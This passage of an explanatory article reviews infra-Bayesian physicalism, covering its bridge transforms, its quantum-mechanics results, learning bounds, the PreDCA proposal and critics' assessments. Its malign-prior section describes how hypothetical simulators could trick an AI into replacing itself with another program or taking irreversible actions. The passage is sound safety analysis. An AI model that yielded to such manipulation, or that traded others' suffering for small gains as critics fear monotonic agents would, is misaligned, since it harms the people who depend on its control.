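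Ogren's proofs concern what the post calls computationalist hypotheses, which are beliefs about outputs and realized computations with the physical states left out. Such a hypothesis can't be sure that 7 × 9 is 63 unless the universe computes 7 × 9 somewhere. Ogren proves that:

- the conservative transform always produces a computationalist hypothesis, once the physical states are dropped;
- applying the transform to a computationalist hypothesis gives the same hypothesis back;
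- every computationalist hypothesis can come out of the transform, including those on which certain programs are definitely not running.

Intersections and weighted averages of computationalist hypotheses are also computationalist hypotheses. Ogren describes such properties as unsurprising and as weak evidence that the concept is natural.

In 2021 Kosoy and Appel had already considered keeping only the maximal points, as a "cheap way to escape monotonicity". They rejected the idea because it breaks compatibility with refinement, which they expected to damage the agent's ability to learn. Ogren confirms that it breaks this compatibility, using a counterexample with one program that has two possible outputs and only one possible physical state. An agent that knows nothing about the output concludes that the program isn't running. An agent that is sure of the output concludes that it is running,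 because a hypothesis that takes a fact for granted always treats it as realized. The second agent's belief is a narrower version of the first's, but it leads to a conclusion the first agent ruled out.

The same thing happens when the physical description becomes more detailed. If a coarse description leaves out a screen that shows the program's output, the conservative agent is sure that the program isn't running, and turns out to be wrong once the description includes the screen. The liberal transform avoided such reversals by never ruling a program out. The monotonicity principle followed from that property, which the new version gives up.

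It is still unclear whether this harms learning, as Kosoy and Appel feared. Ogren calls the missing link to learning theory the framework's biggest gap. Nobody has yet defined regret for physicalist agents in a way that makes learning possible, let alone proved a bound on it. Ogren also hopes for a list of properties that only one bridge transform could satisfy, which might show whether the conservative version is right.

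The revision matters for mindcrime, which is harm to people simulated on a computer. Ogren argues that a physicalist agent avoids mindcrime by default because it cares about a person's computation wherever it runs, including in the agent's own reasoning. Such an agent could use rough heuristics to predict that someone would suffer without running the full computation. But the agent must be able to prefer that a computation not run, which is possible only with the conservative transform. Ogren adds that fear of mindcrime might interfere with learning, and that the agent might need permission to take the risk on one trusted computer.

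### Quantum mechanics as a test

Kosoy told Filan that quantum mechanics is a good test case for the theory, because confusion about it seems to come from the same gap in philosophy as the problem of naturalized induction. The Born rule turns a quantum system's wavefunction into probabilities for the results of any one measurement. But quantum mechanics gives no joint probabilities for measurements that nobody can make together, such as exact position and exact momentum.

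Physicists disagree about how the wavefunction relates to the world. In the Copenhagen interpretation, each observation collapses it to fit the result. In the many-worlds interpretation there is no collapse, and every result occurs on some branch, which makes it hard to explain why some results are more probable than others. The de Broglie–Bohm interpretation adds particles with definite positions, but it conflicts with special relativity.

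In Kosoy's hypothesis, every observable quantity has a value. The Born rule gives the probabilities for each quantity separately, and the agent has complete Knightian uncertainty about how the quantities are correlated. Suppose that two quantities each reveal a program's output half of the time. The program is realized half of the time if they reveal it on the same occasions, and always if they reveal it on opposite occasions. For an agent that obeys the monotonicity principle, the worst case is the first, because less is realized. Kosoy said it is as if the universe "is really lazy" and runs as few computations as the Born rule allows.

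Kosoy believed that the bridge transform would reproduce all the normal predictions of quantum mechanics, but in 2022 she had only sketched a proof and was confident of the details only in some simple cases. There would be one world with ordinary randomness, and an agent would have several copies only if it did something like a Schrödinger's cat experiment on itself. The theory would be "absolutely not local", meaning distant events could depend on each other in ways that no signal explains. As far as she could tell, it would still be Lorentz invariant, and so consistent with special relativity.

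*Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* later worked this out for a toy agent that records its observations and actions on a memory tape. The claim of a single world and exact agreement with the Copenhagen probabilities both proved false. In the counterexample, an agent measures one qubit, the simplest quantum system, with an even chance of either result. On the Copenhagen view, each result fails to occur half of the time. But one possible joint measurement of the agent and the qubit has an outcome with probability 2/3 under one policy and zero under another that differs only in what the agent does after a particular qubit result. The two distributions overlap by only a third, so that qubit result can fail to occur at most a third of the time.

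What survives is a pair of bounds. Let p be the Copenhagen probability of some set of complete histories, and let U be the highest probability the theory allows for the agent being realized on none of them. Then

1 − √(p(2 − p)) ≤ U ≤ 1 − p.

For the qubit, p is 0.5 and U equals the lower bound, about 0.13. Each result is therefore realized with probability at least 0.87, and both are realized together with probability at least 0.73. That is a form of many-worlds, although some branches may not exist. For improbable events, the bounds are much closer to the usual picture. If an experiment has a one in 10,000 chance of giving wildly misleading statistics, U is at least 0.986, so the agent can plan as if it were almost certain that no copy of it sees them. The exact claims might still hold in the limit where the agent has very many possible actions, but nobody has proved this.

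The agreement about decisions is also approximate. If the agent can always get from any situation to any other, the best achievable total losses under the two interpretations differ by an amount that grows more slowly than the number of steps. Without that condition, the difference can grow faster, because the first observation may determine all later losses. For example, if one result of the qubit measurement leads to a loss of 1 at every step and the other leads to no loss, the average loss per step is 0.5 on the Copenhagen view but only about 0.13 for the physicalist agent, which counts its best-off copy. Both interpretations still recommend the same policies in the long run, since no policy can change the first result.

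In the Wigner's friend thought experiment, a friend measures a particle inside a sealed laboratory, and Wigner then measures the whole laboratory, including the friend. If the friend acts in a certain way and no collapse has occurred, Wigner is certain to get a particular result. If she believes that her observation caused a collapse, she expects an even chance of either result. So if she wants to influence what Wigner sees, she should act differently depending on whether she assumes collapse, and the physicalist calculation agrees with assuming no collapse. A reader objected that Copenhagen is consistent if collapse is only a tool for prediction. But a defender of that view must still specify when the friend should use the tool, because her choice depends on it.

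Kosoy's other two claims from 2022 are unsettled. She later said that the theory might be local in some sense after all, though she had no strong reason to think so. Bell's theorem, the usual argument against local theories of this kind, assumes ordinary probabilities and a single world, and her theory has neither. Compatibility with relativity is still only an expectation. The toy model runs in fixed time steps and has an explicit division between agent and environment, which physicalism is meant to remove. In the model, the agent may also be realized on the first part of a history but on none of its possible continuations, as if the branch had disappeared, and this needs more study.

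The quantum results also depend on the monotonicity principle, which the proofs of the upper bounds use directly. The theory handles infinitely many measurements by adding them a few at a time, and relies on compatibility with refinement to make the resulting beliefs fit together. The conservative transform loses both monotonicity and compatibility with refinement. The lazy universe may also no longer hold, since the worst case for an agent that wants fewer computations would be among the correlations that realize more of them. Ogren lists quantum mechanics without monotonicity as a direction for future research.

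## Which claims have held up, and how have other researchers judged the work?

Kosoy made the claim that bears most directly on safety at the end of the interview. She brought up the malign-prior argument, which she credited to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. According to this argument, an AI using the Solomonoff prior could become almost certain that it is in a simulation, and the simulators could then control what it does.

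### The malign prior

In a hypothetical scenario, another universe has fairly simple laws of physics, and its inhabitants want to take over ours. They know that people here are building a powerful AI, so they simulate that AI and everything it sees. They store the result in something easy to describe in terms of their physics, such as electron spins.

Two hypotheses fit everything the AI has observed. The ordinary hypothesis combines our laws of physics with a long bridge rule that leads from quantum fields to camera pixels. The simulation hypothesis combines the other universe's laws with a short rule for reading the electrons. Kosoy supposed that the simulation hypothesis might be 100 bits shorter. It would then start with 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) times the weight of the ordinary one.

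The simulation hypothesis also explains why the agent sees what it sees, since the simulators picked the agent as a target. The ordinary hypothesis has to specify this separately, because in our universe it is an arbitrary fact that the agent is this computer and not another computer or a clump of dust in outer space.

As long as the simulators copy our world faithfully, no observation counts against the simulation hypothesis. Then, when they choose, they make the simulation diverge. In Kosoy's example, the AI predicts that something wonderful will happen if it replaces itself with a different program, and something horrible if it doesn't. It makes the switch, and by the time the prediction fails, the new program is in charge. One irreversible mistake is enough for this to happen, so the usual defence of Solomonoff induction, that it makes only a limited number of serious mistakes, doesn't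 rule it out.

Filan described a version in which the AI never discovers the deception. The simulators threaten a catastrophe if it ever departs from a certain policy, so it never does and never learns whether the threat is real. Kosoy added that building an AI that only makes predictions wouldn't help, because the simulators could choose a false prediction that leads people to do something irreversible.

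The argument depends on large assumptions. The 100 bits are an illustration, not an estimate. Kosoy and Appel acknowledge that the AI would have to work out in some detail what the simulators want, which would require reasoning about the inhabitants of universes it has never observed. Christiano presented the scenario as speculation and did not expect anyone to build this kind of AI.

Physicalism is supposed to help because its hypotheses contain no bridge rules. The ordinary hypothesis is no longer penalized for the complexity of one, so the simulators lose their main advantage. Kosoy and Appel claim only that the malign hypotheses are then not overwhelmingly likely, and they write that such attacks "are still possible". If the simulators' universe has simpler laws than ours, for example, their hypothesis might still start with more weight. Nobody can work out the exact weights from the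 post, because it doesn't define a simplicity prior for physicalist hypotheses.

The post suggests closing the remaining gap with "consensus" algorithms, which act on a prediction only if every reasonably likely hypothesis agrees with it. If the true hypothesis had 2¹⁰⁰ times less weight than a malign one, the algorithm would have to consider hypotheses of extremely low weight to be sure of including the true one, and so many would qualify that they would rarely all agree. If the weights were closer, it would need to consider far fewer hypotheses.

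Kosoy hoped for a stronger result, based on Aumann's agreement theorem. Under that theorem, two rational agents with the same prior can't go on disagreeing once each knows what the other believes. Cartesian agents don't share a prior in the relevant sense, since each one's hypotheses describe the world from its own point of view. An AI could therefore conclude that it is in a simulation while its user, with the same evidence, does not. Kosoy conjectured that physicalist agents in the same universe would have to agree, in which case the AI could never believe something that would be irrational for its user to believe.

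The 2021 post lists agreement theorems among the problems its authors did not yet know how to approach. About a year later, Kosoy reported little progress on the theory's open problems in general. The claimed protection against malign priors therefore rests on an informal argument about description lengths.

Kosoy's own caveat also makes the remedy look less necessary. If a Cartesian agent with a powerful enough computer can discover physicalism, it may escape some of these problems without anyone designing it to. She still saw advantages in starting with a physicalist agent. One reason, given in the post, is that a highly intelligent Cartesian agent would give physicalism a low prior probability and need a lot of data to learn it. The prior is low because the hypothesis has to include the agent's source code, and under the Solomonoff prior only agents with long source code can be highly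 intelligent.

Others have doubted that the simulation problem has a general solution. A mathematician who spent three and a half months studying the theory with Kosoy as mentor agreed that physicalist agents avoid Christiano's trap. But few people have looked for similar traps, and the mathematician worried that an agent so willing to reason about other universes might make concessions to beings that don't exist. Another reader pointed out that the AI might be right that a superintelligence is simulating our world, in which case no choice of prior would protect anyone from it.

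### Guarantees about learning

Kosoy told Filan that she and Appel had not proved any loss bounds for physicalist agents, but she described the simplest kind she expected. If an agent can do an experiment that reveals which universe it is in, without losing anything by doing it, the agent should do as well as if it had known from the start. The same should be true of any calculation that it can run on its computer without losing anything. These assumptions leave out the hardest cases, such as an experiment that might destroy the agent.

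Kosoy reviewed the post herself about a year after publishing it. She considered it largely up to date and had found no new problems with the framework. She had spent most of the year on regret bounds for bandits, problems in which an agent repeatedly chooses among several options and learns from the results. She still thought the strongest objection was the conflict between the monotonicity principle and human preferences, and every solution she knew of required "biting a strange philosophical bullet". But she called the theory her best guess about naturalized induction, and thought it might describe the type of mind that all sufficiently advanced minds eventually become.

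The work on bandits led to *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* in 2024. In an ordinary bandit problem, each option has a fixed but unknown probability distribution over results. In Kosoy's version, each option has a convex set of distributions, and an adversary can pick a different member of the set every round. The regret bounds limit the gap between the agent's reward and the reward it could have guaranteed by knowing the sets from the start.

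For a class of problems with a linear structure, Kosoy found that regret over n rounds grows roughly as √n. If the best option leads the others by a suitably defined clear margin, regret grows only as log n. Leaving aside constants and logarithmic factors, √n means a total regret of about 100 after 10,000 rounds, or 0.01 per round, and about 1,000 after a million rounds, or 0.001 per round. So the average result approaches the guaranteed value even though the agent never learns what the adversary will do.

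Neither these bounds nor those that Appel and Kosoy proved in 2025 for a form of reinforcement learning cover physicalist agents. Both sets of bounds are for Cartesian agents, which don't have to work out which programs the universe is running. As of April 2025, when *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* removed the monotonicity requirement, there was still no workable definition of regret for physicalist agents. The "fair" counterfactuals, which Kosoy and Appel introduced so that agents could trust their memories, therefore remain unconfirmed.

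No one knows how much computing power a physicalist agent would need. Filan asked whether such an agent would be like AIXI, elegant but impossible to run. Kosoy replied that this depends on the prior, as it does in ordinary reinforcement learning. The Solomonoff prior makes the best policy uncomputable, and a bounded version of it makes the policy extremely hard to compute, but a prior over small, simple environments can make it easy to compute. She had very preliminary results suggesting that some infra-Bayesian problems are about as hard as their classical counterparts. She also mentioned that another group had proved a regret bound for zero-sum games that, when translated, applies to an infra-Bayesian problem. These results also concern agents separate from their environments.

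### Alignment proposals

In her review of the post, Kosoy named one important development, an alignment proposal called PreDCA that depends on physicalism. She later renamed it Physicalist Superimitation. It draws on a measure of intelligence from the 2021 post:

g = −log Pr[a random policy has a loss no higher than the agent's].

If one random policy in 1,024 does at least as well as the agent, then g is 10, using base-2 logarithms. The measure depends on the loss function, so a program can be highly intelligent relative to one goal but not another. In outline, an AI following the proposal looks for the intelligent programs whose choices led to its own creation, works out which goals their behaviour serves best, and pursues those goals on their behalf.

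Kosoy called PreDCA the most promising direction she knew for solving alignment, but she described it as an informal demonstration of what physicalism could do. PreDCA has the weaknesses of the theory it is based on. The mathematician she had mentored didn't examine the proposal closely, because it would put a physicalist agent in charge of the universe, and the mathematician thought an agent bound by the monotonicity principle should never have that role. The 2025 revision might remove that objection, but it doesn't show that the AI would identify the right people or infer their goals correctly.

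### Reactions to infra-Bayesianism

Most published judgments concern infra-Bayesianism in general, and many come from readers who could not follow the mathematics. One reviewer named the original 2020 sequence as a favourite among that year's work on the foundations of agency, "without actually understanding it". The reviewer liked the idea that a mind can hold a hypothesis about one small part of the world without assigning probabilities to the rest, but objected that the theory still required operations no physical agent could carry out, such as considering every possible hypothesis.

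Two weeks before the interview, a job offer for someone to help communicate the theory appeared on LessWrong, the forum where Kosoy and Appel publish much of their work. It is one of nearly 70 posts listed on the forum's *Infra-Bayesianism* page. At least seven people besides Kosoy and Appel have written introductions to the theory, and in 2023 one researcher offered a $500 prize for an explanation in the language of game theory. Kosoy and Appel no longer recommend starting with their own *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, partly because its notation is obsolete.

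Some readers understood the theory well enough to dispute it. One argued that its solution to Newcomb's problem only returns what its designers put in. In this reader's view, the infinite reward for a false forecast only makes the agent ignore that case, so it would be more honest to exclude it by hand. Kosoy pointed to the newer version without the infinite reward, but mainly replied that a classical reinforcement learner that repeatedly plays an arbitrary Newcomb-like game can fail to find the best strategy, while an infra-Bayesian learner provably finds it whenever the game meets the pseudocausality condition. She suspected that no learner could do well in all the remaining games. Her critic expected more of a learning agent and was not persuaded.

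In the same exchange, Kosoy corrected herself about physicalist agents, for which pseudocausality is not the right condition. In a repeated version of transparent Newcomb where an ordinary infra-Bayesian agent fails, a physicalist agent would take only the large box, but it can fail in other problems. In one example, a player presses one of two buttons and then plays Newcomb's problem, and Omega fills the opaque box only if the player would take that box alone after pressing either button. An agent using updateless decision theory follows the policy that looks best before any observation, so it takes one box and gets the million. A physicalist agent might take both. It treats a copy as itself only if the copy did what it would really do, so it can't predict the choice of a copy that pressed the other button.

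Another objection, raised by one commenter, is that worst-case reasoning would lead an infra-Bayesian agent to make the wrong assumptions in situations that are worse than chance would produce. Random interference makes most everyday situations worse, because people have already arranged things to suit themselves. But a meteorite that lands in a minefield will probably improve it by setting off some of the mines. The commenter proposed that the agent should expect disturbances to push the world towards a random state instead of the worst one. The agent can still learn a hypothesis in which interference helps, so the criticism applies mainly to what it assumes before it has learned much.

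The most detailed assessment is a long and mostly critical review published in February 2023 by a mathematician mentored by Kosoy. It begins with the case for studying idealised agents, using chess as an example. Nobody can predict a champion's moves by examining neurons, but it is possible to prove that perfect play avoids a four-move checkmate, and strong players are close enough to perfect to avoid it too. The reviewer doubted that the first dangerous AIs would be close enough to any ideal for this approach to work. Napoleon had goals and beliefs and generally acted on them, but a theory of ideal agents would not have helped British generals predict his next move. Kosoy's agenda could answer this objection by building AI on principles that people understand, or by developing a theory of deep learning that shows which ideal it approximates. The reviewer expected transformative AI to arrive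 before anyone could build AI that way, and thought that even a very successful theory of deep learning would describe something far from any ideal agent.

The reviewer also thought the theory had few results for the amount of machinery, and found it hard to name a desirable property that anyone had proved of infra-Bayesian agents and that AIXI lacked. The theory hadn't addressed traps, which are actions that an agent can't safely test because their harm can't be undone. Still, the reviewer thought infra-Bayesianism dealt with non-realizability better than classical theory and handled Newcomb-like problems well, and called the output impressive for two people working for a few years. The reviewer advised newcomers to try their own approach first. The regret bounds of 2024 and 2025 partly address the complaint about results, since they guarantee performance in settings where an ordinary Bayesian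 agent has no such guarantee. They have no bearing on whether real AI systems will resemble the theory's agents, which was another doubt about the work.

### Verdicts on physicalism

Far fewer people have judged infra-Bayesian physicalism itself. In the comments on the 2021 post, one reader interested in naturalized induction found infra-Bayesianism too confusing to comment on the theory. Another forgot what the symbols meant soon after Kosoy and Appel defined them, and guessed that becoming familiar with them would take a year. Kosoy pointed to the post's notation guide and explained the monotonicity principle without symbols. She also said that Appel was working on a textbook.

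The 2023 review gives the only extended assessment. The reviewer found the questions behind physicalism more interesting than the rest of the agenda and liked the idea of hypotheses that describe the world from no one's point of view. The reviewer also thought it a good sign that the theory, in dealing with bridge rules, had produced an answer to the separate problem of how an agent's values can survive a change in its picture of the world. If the agent values computations, its goals still refer to something after it learns that everything is made of atoms.

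But the reviewer doubted that physicalist hypotheses would be as short as Kosoy hoped, because they must include beliefs about what programs return and how those results relate to physics. Kosoy answered that any agent needs beliefs about computations it hasn't run, so physicalism does not add this requirement. The reviewer accepted that the bridge rule was gone but was still unsure whether the argument contained a hidden trick. The mathematics was also an obstacle, and even the simplest toy example was hard to calculate.

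The reviewer's decisive objection was to the monotonicity principle, which prevents an agent from counting any computation as worse than nothing. Such an agent would create a world full of torture in exchange for one ice cream. Kosoy had suggested that resources are probably finite, so the agent would rather use them for something good. The reviewer replied that it might still force people into labour camps to settle the universe slightly sooner, or create torture chambers so that somebody could enjoy being rescued from one. The reviewer concluded that physicalism was "a failed framework", and that nobody could remove the principle without changing the whole machinery.

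In April 2023 the same mathematician argued that the problem goes beyond physicalism. Suppose an infra-Bayesian agent thinks a second identical instance of someone's suffering adds less harm than the first. Infra-Bayesian agents assume the worst about whatever they know nothing about, so this one may assume that countless copies of any suffering it could cause already exist, perhaps hidden inside quarks. One more copy then makes almost no difference. The agent makes no such assumption about pleasures, so causing pain for a small pleasure looks worthwhile to it.

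Kosoy replied that this follows only if the agent's uncertainty allows anything at all to be running somewhere. Physicalism includes that assumption because it gives hypotheses good mathematical properties when the description of the world becomes more detailed. She conjectured that these properties matter for learning but said nobody knew whether they were necessary. She also stressed she wasn't proposing to build an all-powerful AI on the first set of philosophical assumptions that came to mind.

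Another critic thought the theory fails because it is meant to explain both how a capable agent reasons and what it should value. This critic thought physicalism might work if it dealt only with reasoning. The 2025 revision instead keeps the link between values and computations but drops the monotonicity principle, which answers the 2023 reviewer's main objection.
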